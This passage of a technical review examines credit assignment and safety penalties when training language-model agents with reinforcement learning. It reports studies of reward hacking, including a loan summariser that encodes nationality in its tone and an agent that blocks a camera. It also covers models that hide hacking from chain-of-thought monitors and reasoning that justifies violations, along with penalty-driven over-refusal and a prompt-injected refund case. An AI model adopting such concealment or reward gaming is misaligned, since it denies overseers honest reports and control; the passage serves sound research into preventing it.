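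Repeated penalties cause a similar problem within a rollout. If a detector flags every step that the agent takes while logged in as administrator, ten such steps incur a total penalty of 6 instead of 0.6. The agent can then reduce its penalty more by stopping early than by undoing the damage. Applying the penalty once, when the agent first logs in, avoids this. Reversing the penalty when the agent logs out would leave the violation unpenalised, because the two terms would cancel, as in potential-based shaping.

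Some algorithms also count a single penalty twice. GiGPO adds a trajectory term to its comparison of actions in the same state. If a penalty at step 2 enters both, the password action in the example gets a credit of −0.05 − 0.05 = −0.1. GiGPO also counts task rewards twice, so the balance between penalty and task reward at step 2 doesn't change. But the trajectory term also applies the penalty at step 3, where the correct queries in A and B get −0.05 again. To avoid penalising those queries, a designer would have to leave the penalty out of the trajectory term.

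### Detector errors and over-refusal

All the calculations so far assume that the detector is right. Suppose that it misses 30% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. With λ = 0.6, using the password costs 0.42 on average and requesting access costs 0.06. The difference is 0.36, less than the required 0.4, so the agent goes back to using the password. In general, the multiplier has to exceed

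0.4 / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

which is 0.67 here.

False alarms limit how far the multiplier λ can be raised above that. An agent that refuses the task receives no reward and no penalty. Requesting access has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.1λ, which falls to zero at λ = 5, so above 5 the best policy is to refuse. The usable range shrinks quickly for harder tasks. If the request led to success only 5% of the time, refusing would be better for any λ above 0.5.

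False alarms are another reason to penalise single steps rather than whole rollouts. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, 47% of safe 64-step rollouts contain at least one flag. Penalising the whole rollout for any flag would therefore punish nearly half of them and favour shorter attempts. A penalty at the flagged step does not affect later steps, although it still lowers the returns of earlier ones.

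Random errors mostly weaken the penalty, but the agent can learn to exploit a consistent blind spot. The unmarked tool calls in Sha and colleagues' training are an example, and the miss rate measured before training would not have revealed them. Judges also have consistent preferences. Agarwal and colleagues measured a bias towards one position in the pair and reduced it by randomising the order. Schmidgall and colleagues found that their automatic grader's clinical scores correlated only moderately with psychiatrists' scores (about 0.57), and that the gain from training shrank from 0.27 to 0.17 under a judge from another company.

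If the detector also reads the agent's written reasoning, as Agarwal and colleagues' judge does, the agent may learn to change its writing instead of its actions. The next section covers this problem. For actions, the most useful safeguard is to recheck the detector against human labels during training, on rollouts from the current policy, and to track refusals of benign tasks as well as violations.

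## Should some steps, or the model's reasoning, be shielded from reward?

When a step's return includes later rewards, an agent can learn to prepare for later steps, including by setting up a violation. If the detector misses the violation, the steps that set it up are rewarded too. One proposal therefore trains each step without reward from later steps. Another does not penalize the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

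### Training each step without later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, present a method from Google DeepMind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to pay off. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its full return. MONA keeps only the immediate reward and adds an overseer's judgement:

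r^I(sₜ, aₜ) + r^A(sₜ, aₜ)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a judge model or a hand-written rule, but it must predict the action's consequences without observing them. Rewarding each action with only these two terms amounts to setting the discount γ to 0, so MONA is incompatible with uniform credit.

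In the version of the data-access example where the agent can search the files for passwords in step 1, searching raises the chance of success from 50% to 82%, so ordinary training favours the search by 0.32. MONA does not count this later success when rewarding step 1. If the overseer sees no good reason to search for passwords and prefers listing the sources, the agent learns to list the sources, even if no detector would have caught the later use of a password.

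Step 2 shows the limits of this protection. An overseer who predicts only how useful each action is would rate the password at 0.9 and the request at 0.5, and MONA would reinforce the password. With MONA, the overseer doesn't need to recognise a scheme spread over several steps, but still has to recognise that an individual action is unsafe.

Potential-based shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged because they cancel over a trajectory. Approval resembles these rewards, but with no later rewards in the sum, nothing cancels, so approval determines what the agent learns. If the overseer could predict the value of every state under the best policy, the agent would act optimally. Any error in those predictions directly affects the agent's behaviour.

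### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments built to tempt the agent, using the same rewards for both methods.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | writes correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passes them | earns less measured reward but writes better code |
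| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | hides the nationality in the tone of the summary | decides without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | pushes in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In the programming task, the agent wrote tests in step 1 and code in step 2. A language model scored the tests for correctness and validity but not for coverage, and the code earned a reward for passing them. Ordinary training therefore rewarded the agent at step 2 for having written tests that were too easy at step 1. Agents trained with MONA did better on held-out tests. The plots show ten training runs per method, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

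In the loan data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary cited a "very low debt-to-income ratio" in her favour. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary described her margin as extremely low. Swapping nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but left MONA's unchanged.

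The hidden signal seems to have come mainly from the reward for the loan decision, which was also credited to the summary, rather than from the monitor's penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent would have earned more by stating the nationality openly. It still hid the nationality, probably because the model was already reluctant to mention it.

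The camera task allowed longer sequences, but it was a small grid world and the agent wasn't a language model. These results are good evidence that cutting off later rewards removes the incentive for this kind of hack, but they provide little evidence about whether an overseer could guide an agent through 64 steps of software engineering.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained on approval learns only plans whose value the overseer can recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would not have approved it in advance. The researchers accept that agents trained with MONA will, almost by definition, receive less reward than agents trained in the ordinary way, and in early 2025 they advised against using it for the systems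 of the time. MONA's value depends on how much the measured reward differs from what the designer wants. In the programming task they differed greatly, and MONA produced the more capable agent.

Approval can also be wrong. A person may approve a flattering answer, or a judge may overlook code that hard-codes the expected test outputs. MONA does not prevent these hacks, because each takes a single step. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making an action look more promising than it is.

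Improving approval by checking what happens after the action brings the problem back. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model finish each loan task and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to encode the nationality, because the frozen model responded to the summary's tone. Most of the step-level methods described earlier would fail in the same way. Continuations, anchor-state returns and critics trained on outcomes all score a step using information about how the rest of the task went, which MONA has to exclude. A judge that reads only the step and predicts its usefulness would be compatible with MONA.

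Between the two extremes, a designer can let each step receive rewards from only the next M steps. In the camera task, noisier approval required a longer horizon, M, for good performance, but too long a horizon brought back the hack. Even with heavy noise, at least one horizon gave good performance without hacking. Finding such a horizon in a real task would be hard because the designer would have to know how many steps an undetected hack takes.

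MONA removes a reason to learn multi-step hacks but doesn't stop a model from attempting them. The model may have learned long-term strategies in earlier training, and MONA doesn't erase those.

### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

Most current agents write out their reasoning before each action, and a *monitor*, usually another language model, can read it for signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning often states a bad plan openly, which makes the plan easy to detect and tempting to penalise. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's 2025 conclusion that optimising the reasoning directly can cause a model to hide its intent.

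A more recent case appears in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty had reached the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | rose by 26% |
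| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features in the second row track the number of hacks, hacking increased under the penalty, with 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Openly mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

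Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, where mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is fairly strong evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change in wording. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the 26% rise in hacking, since an agent with an exploitable reward may hack more as training goes on even if no one penalises its reasoning.

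Developers have also exposed reasoning to reward by mistake. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that this happened in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos. At OpenAI, a grader that could read the reasoning scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

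Redwood Research mostly agrees, but describes a harmful effect that OpenAI's tests could have missed. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score of only those trajectories. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood Research expects the effect of such weak pressure to grow in proportion to the amount of training, so a tiny influence on the reward could matter in a very large run. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could make the influence larger than this rule suggests.

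### Why hiding the reasoning from the grader is not enough

The simplest precaution is to show the grader only the action. Reward can still shape the reasoning, as the policy gradient makes clear. Let c be the reasoning, o the action that follows it, and A the advantage of the step. The step contributes

∇ log π(c | s) · A + ∇ log π(o | s, c) · A

to the update. Even if A depends only on the action, it multiplies the reasoning's term too. Uniform credit goes further and applies the result of the whole rollout to every piece of reasoning in it.

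Much of this credit is accidental and averages out, as it does for any step that didn't affect the outcome. The rest goes to reasoning that made a rewarded action more likely. For instance, if a grader penalises outputs that mention a password, reasoning that never mentions one is less likely to lead to such an output, so it has a positive advantage. Training then reinforces that reasoning even though no grader read it. More precise credit assignment would not prevent this, because the reasoning did contribute to the reward.

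*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes a related argument about agents that are rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. If violations still earn more reward on average than compliance, training can favour reasoning that justifies them, even when the reward does not score the reasoning. The faulty detector in the previous section creates this situation, because using the password still earns slightly more reward than requesting access (0.48 compared with 0.44). A thought such as "the administrator must have left this password for me" makes the higher-reward action more likely, so it receives credit.

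Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested the effect of a flawed reward based only on the output. They trained three open models on three tasks, applying the same advantage to the reasoning and the output. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the models compared two equally good responses and were rewarded for choosing the one from Gemini. In the third, code earned a reward for passing some but not all of the test cases.

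By the end of training, the models exploited the reward in at least 93% of cases on the first two tasks and at least 59% on coding. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these rollouts on average. In the word-limit task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times as much.

Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models mainly reason about what the prompt says, while training moves their output toward what the reward favours. The reasoning in the word-limit task became uninformative largely because nothing made it change with the behaviour. This result seems different from concealment under pressure, because the reward never favoured innocent-looking reasoning for its own sake.

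### Masking the reasoning tokens

A stricter precaution is *masking*, which applies the penalty only to the action's tokens when updating the model. The task reward can still train the reasoning.

Masking can teach the agent to plan an action that is penalized. In the data-access example, suppose that before step 2 the agent writes a plan, choosing the password or the request half the time each, and then follows its plan 99% of the time. A perfect detector catches every use of the password, which carries a penalty of 0.6. If the penalty also applies to the plan, planning to use the password is worth about 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and planning the request about 0.5, so the agent learns to plan the request. If masking limits the penalty to the action, the two plans appear to be worth 0.9 and 0.5, so the agent learns to plan on using the password.

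The penalty pushes the agent to abandon that plan when it acts, but the push is weak because the agent rarely does anything else. For a choice between two options, the average update to the log-odds is p(1 − p) times the difference in value, where p is the probability of one option. The update towards planning to use the password is therefore about 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, while the update against carrying out the plan is only 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.001. At first, the unsafe action would become more common despite the penalty. If the penalty eventually stopped the agent from carrying out the plan, the agent would write that it was going to use the password and then request access, so its reasoning would no longer predict its actions.

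Masking the task reward as well would remove this conflict, but it would also keep the agent from learning to reason better about the task. In Yan and Hewitt's word-limit task, full masking probably wouldn't have helped the monitor either, because the models' reasoning would have stayed focused on the prompt while the models learned to exceed the limit in their output.

Masking also doesn't fully isolate the reasoning, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the action. An update that makes the model avoid certain words or topics in its actions can make it avoid them in its reasoning too. Redwood Research notes that researchers have observed this spillover from rewards on outputs, and considers it plausible that it matters more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading of reasoning. Using separate weights for reasoning and acting would prevent the spillover, but would require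 training and running a second model. The reasoning model would also still need some reward, which could still favour convenient justifications.

### Making the reasoning more informative

Yan and Hewitt's remedy changes the prompt instead of the reward. They collect rollouts from across training that earned different rewards and ask a language model to infer what the reward favours. They keep the description that most helps an untrained model earn the reward, then add it to the prompt during training. The agent learns to discuss the actual reward in its reasoning. On coding, one model wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

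This method can be used without knowing the flaw in advance, but it needs rollouts that reveal the flaw and extra work to describe the reward. It makes the hack easier to see but doesn't reduce the reward for it. Someone still has to act on the monitor's output, and if they turn that output into a penalty, training will again put pressure on the model's reasoning.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards the model's reasoning for disclosing what influenced the answer, which is the opposite of shielding it. The training prompts contain an intervention meant to push the answer towards a particular outcome. In separate calls, a frozen language model checks whether the answer shows that outcome and whether the reasoning attributes it to the intervention. The reward used for GRPO training is highest when both are true and zero when neither is.

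This rewards informative reasoning, but only about influences that the designer thought to include. It also gives the agent two new ways to earn reward: following the intervention more often, since an unaffected answer earns nothing, and mentioning the intervention whether or not it made a difference. A designer could detect unwarranted mentions by removing the intervention's effect and checking whether the agent still claims that effect in its reasoning.

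Shielding may also protect less over time. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains, and that better pretraining lets models do more without written reasoning. For developers who rely on a monitor today, the Gemini run still supports keeping the reasoning out of the grader's view and using the agent's actions to judge whether a penalty worked, since the agent's wording can improve while its behaviour gets worse.

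## How can one check that credit went to the right step?

We know the success rates in the data-access example, so we can compare any method's credit with the true advantages. In a real task nobody knows these rates, so most papers report how often the trained agent succeeds, which is indirect evidence about credit and can mislead. More direct checks test different things, depending on what "correct credit" means.

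### Four meanings of correct credit

The claim that a method credits steps correctly can mean that:

- it gets the *size* of each step's effect right, such as −0.2 for requesting access
- it gets the *order* right, so that steps with larger effects get more credit
- it finds the *cause* of a particular failure, such as the wrong query in rollout D
- its credit is *useful for training*

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. Uniform credit doesn't rank the steps of a rollout, yet its average update is exact. A poor baseline can also reverse the ranking without biasing training. Suppose the baseline for the state before step 2 is 0.8 too low. The request in rollout C then gets −0.2 + 0.8 = +0.6, more than the +0.5 for the query that rescued the task, but the expected update stays the same. Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, therefore stresses that a score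 can fail a ranking test and still train an agent well.

### Measuring an effect by replay

*Replay* uses continuations, described earlier, to measure the effect of a single step. All continuations start from the state before the step, but some repeat the original action and others take an alternative. The measured effect is the original action's success rate minus the average success rate of the alternatives. The original action needs rerunning because its recorded outcome is only one random draw.

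The result is not quite the advantage. If π is the probability that the policy chooses the action, then

advantage = (1 − π) × (Q of the action − average Q of the other actions)

For the request, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.2, while replay gives −0.4. The gap can be much larger. If the agent makes a vital choice correctly 99% of the time and every alternative fails, replay gives 1 but the advantage is only 0.01. Replay would rank this step first, although the agent has almost nothing left to learn there.

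### How well does replay agree with itself?

Haiyue Zhang took 43 ALFWorld trajectories by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and chose four steps from each, 172 in total. At each step, the model continued 16 times from the original action and 16 times from each of four alternatives. Zhang then repeated the measurement with a second, independent set of continuations. Together, the two sets, or "banks", contain 27,520 continuations and took about 28 GPU-hours.

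The disagreement between the two banks shows how noisy replay is, though neither bank gives the true effects. The table compares estimates from bank A, using different numbers of continuations per action, with estimates from bank B, using all 16. Pearson correlation measures how well the estimates agree on the size of the effects, and Spearman correlation on their order.

| Continuations per action in bank A | Pearson | Spearman | Average difference |
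|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

More continuations greatly improved agreement on size but hardly improved agreement on order, probably because most effects were close to zero. A few large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation, while Spearman depends just as much on the order of the many tiny ones, which is mostly noise. Agreement on order was better within single trajectories. The banks agreed on which of two steps had the higher effect in 103 of 150 untied pairs (69%), but another 108 pairs were tied in at least one bank.

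The weak agreement on order may matter less for training than it seems. The policy update weights each step by the size of its credit, so swapping two steps that each have almost no effect barely changes the update.

Only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. The other 169 steps may still have mattered, because the test is very conservative. Even if all 80 continuations from a step fail, the interval for its effect runs from about −0.28 to +0.28.

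### Do credit scores agree with replay?

The same paper tests two kinds of credit score against an older set of replays with only three continuations per action. One score comes from a 72B judge model that rates each step −1, 0 or 1. The other is adapted from HCAPO, the hindsight method described earlier.

Within a trajectory, the judge's median rank correlation with replay was 0.114 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.17), which is weak but better than chance. For the hindsight score, it was 0.019 (−0.11 to 0.08), which is not distinguishable from chance. The paper doesn't test the difference between the two, so these results don't establish that the judge is better.

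Noise in the replays may have hidden much of the agreement. Across the 172 steps, the older replays had a rank correlation of only 0.063 with bank B, so even a perfect score could have correlated poorly with them. The judge's median correlation with bank B, which is more precise, was 0.775 on the 13 trajectories it covers. On those same trajectories, the median was also 0.775 with the older replays, so the higher figure comes from the choice of trajectories and not from bank B's extra continuations.

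The hindsight score may favour actions that the policy already considered likely, whether or not they helped. The gap between the score and the replayed effect had a median rank correlation of 0.752 with the probability that the policy had given the action.

### Does a score find a better step to change?

A credit score could also help an agent recover from failure by showing which step to change. Haiyue Zhang tested this on 30 failed trajectories, using the score to choose one of the four steps, bank A's results to choose the best alternative action at that step, and bank B to measure how often that action led to success.

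At the steps with the lowest hindsight score, the new action succeeded 10.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for rerunning the original action, a gain of 8.54 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 20.6). The same procedure at a randomly chosen step succeeded 6.9% of the time, so using the score added 3.33 points over random choice. The interval for that advantage is −2.1 to 13.3, so it could be zero. Choosing the step where the policy had been least confident gave the same average results as using the score, and selected the same step in 23 of the 30 cases.

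This comparison tests recovery more directly than credit. A harmful action does much worse than its alternatives, so a good credit score should find the steps where changing the action gains the most. That gain was 8.54 points at the steps chosen by the hindsight score and 3.13 at the random ones. The paper doesn't test this difference, and with only 30 trajectories it could be noise. According to its simulations, even if choosing steps by confidence truly raised success by 5 points over choosing them at random, the advantage would have had only a 46% chance of showing up clearly.

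A further test with new continuations used the hindsight score to choose among 36 to 50 steps per trajectory. The success rate was 6.5% when the score used the known outcome and 7.3% when it didn't, so hindsight had no detectable benefit.

The paper also includes a very short training test, in which a 1.5B model that already solved 77 of 128 tasks was trained for six more updates. It then solved 70 tasks when trained with hindsight information and 72 when trained without it. In the run with hindsight, only 7 of 96 groups contained rollouts with different rewards, so the scores could have little effect on learning. The test therefore can't show whether hindsight credit helps training. The replay results also come from only one environment and one 7B model, and the hindsight score is an adaptation of HCAPO, not its original training method.

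### Which step committed the agent to a harm?

One can also use replay to look for the cause of a single failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but the agent made the decision one step earlier.

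Shah's software, CAR, can resample an action from the same policy, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model. To find the cause of a harm, it resamples at each step by keeping the earlier steps fixed and letting the policy act again from there, then measures how often the harm still occurs.

Redrawing one step also redraws every later one, so a step can appear to have caused harm that came from a later step. Suppose the harm in rollout A is the use of the password in step 2. Redrawing from step 1 lowers the probability of harm from 1 to 0.5, although listing the sources in step 1 had nothing to do with the harm. Redrawing from step 2 also lowers it to 0.5, and redrawing from step 3 leaves it at 1. CAR therefore attributes the harm to the last step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which is step 2 in this example. Shah calls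 this step the *point of commitment*.

The value formulas from the first section offer an alternative. Each of CAR's effects equals credit with λ = 1, which is the final outcome minus the value before the step, with harm in place of reward. Subtracting the next step's effect from a step's effect gives that step's contribution, which is 0 for listing the sources and 0.5 for using the password. This needs no extra continuations and measures every step's contribution instead of identifying only one step.

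The commitment rule also depends on how many continuations CAR runs. Suppose an agent that has decided on a refund still backs out 5% of the time. With 20 continuations, CAR would probably assign blame to the decision. With 1,000, it would detect the small effect of redrawing the refund call and assign blame to that call instead. If the policy always takes the unsafe action, redrawing changes nothing and no step appears responsible, so an investigator would have to force a safe action.

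Sometimes two steps cause a failure only together. CAR can divide responsibility between them with *Shapley values*. A step's Shapley value is how much holding it to its original action changes the probability of failure, averaged over every order in which the steps could be held to theirs.

Shah tested both methods on small simulations with a planted cause. In a three-step simulation where the middle step was decisive, the commitment rule found it. In another, two steps both had to go wrong to cause a failure. The paper's figures imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so keeping both mistakes in place raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 1. The exact Shapley values are then 0.455 for each step, and CAR estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for an irrelevant third step. These tests show that the calculations work, but the simulations are much simpler than a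 real agent's task.

### How accurate are judges that read the transcript?

Asking a language model which step caused the failure takes less work. Shah cites an accuracy of about 14% for the best such judges on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents. The benchmark's labels mark each run's *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success.

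The 14% figure is out of date for the best methods. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods with three recent models: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The paper's own method, also called DeFA, first maps how later steps use the results of earlier ones. The table gives the range across the three models. Who&When Pro is a newer benchmark with deliberately inserted errors.

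| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within one step | Who&When Pro, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole transcript | 15–18% | 46–47% | 68–72% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 55–57% | 76–80% |

A single reading is still no more accurate than the old figure suggests, but many of its errors are close to the right step. Even DeFA identifies the wrong step in about half of the original benchmark's failures, which is a reason for caution about training methods that let a judge decide which steps get credit.

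High scores on these benchmarks can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their failures from customer service tasks. Most of these agents had given up, and the labelling convention places such failures near the end. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how much better a judge does than the best rule that uses only a step's position.

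Who&When Pro has a similar problem. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that a predictor can match or beat GPT-4.1 by using cues in the benchmark, without ever checking one step against another. Scores of 80% may therefore overstate how well judges trace causes.

### Why higher success does not prove accurate credit

A new credit method usually changes something besides which steps get credit, such as the size of the updates, the noise or the preference for short solutions. For example, nearly half of GAGPO's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld depended on discounting.

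A useful control is to give the same credit to randomly chosen steps, as Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did in *Coverage, Not Targeting*. They trained Qwen3-14B on customer service tasks from τ²-bench, starting every method from the same rollouts. The table shows average scores on held-out tasks after one policy update.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.522 |
| Success or failure only, uniform credit | 0.484 |
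| Partial progress, uniform credit | 0.563 |
| Partial progress, credit on the steps that made progress | 0.510 |
| Partial progress, credit on random steps | 0.513 |

Crediting the steps that made progress gave a gain of 2.6 points (compare the second and fourth rows), but crediting random steps did just as well. A paper without the random-step comparison could easily have attributed the gain to accurate credit. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, crediting progress steps and crediting random steps again gave nearly equal results, both about 3.5 points below uniform credit.

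In 98% of rollouts, all the credit went to one step, usually the final change to the database, although success required a chain of five to eight tool calls. The necessary lookups got no credit because the progress measure only registers changes to the database.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on real agents, crediting steps by this progress measure was no better than crediting them at random. These experiments don't support their broader conclusion that the number of steps that receive credit matters more than which ones do. In their simulation, where the causal steps were known, targeted credit scored 0.89 when every necessary step had its own reward, compared with 0.53 for uniform credit. Accurate credit can therefore help a great deal, but only if it reaches most of the steps that matter.

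Few methods have faced such a control. PROVER is a partial exception, because it beat a version that measured random segments by 4.7 points.

The evidence also comes from a narrow set of tasks and models. Of the nine agent results listed in Chenchen Zhang's survey, five are from ALFWorld or WebShop, six use Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and none uses a model larger than 8 billion. Most of the comparisons of anchor-state methods described earlier also use small Qwen models in these two environments, whose recurring states suit those methods. In the survey's informal count, only 2 of 41 credit assignment papers reported variance or confidence intervals, and none compared methods at equal compute.

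### Tasks with a known decisive step

The most direct test is a task in which the designer knows the correct credit. Chenchen Zhang proposes three kinds:

- reasoning problems where a very large number of continuations measures the value of every step
- simulated agent tasks with planned decision points, where one can calculate the correct credit
- tasks for several agents with a known division of responsibility

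The calculated credit has to match the current policy. Using the password has an advantage of +0.2 when the agent uses it half the time, but only +0.04 when the agent uses it 90% of the time. A fixed answer key would therefore become wrong as training progressed. The values are easy to recalculate if the task has a few planned decisions.

Inserting errors into ordinary tasks is easier. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) picked a random step, restarted the agent there with an instruction to make a certain kind of mistake, and labelled that step as decisive if the run failed. The label is correct only if the agent would have succeeded without the instruction. One could check this by rerunning the agent from that step without it. The labels also don't measure how large the step's effect was, or identify useful steps in successful runs.

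For a stricter test, a designer could place the choice between the password and the request at step 12 of a 64-step simulation and make the other steps irrelevant. One could then run each method on the same rollouts and measure how often it gives step 12 credit with the right sign and how much credit it gives the other 63 steps. Adding a safety penalty for using the password would show whether the method also assigns that penalty to step 12.
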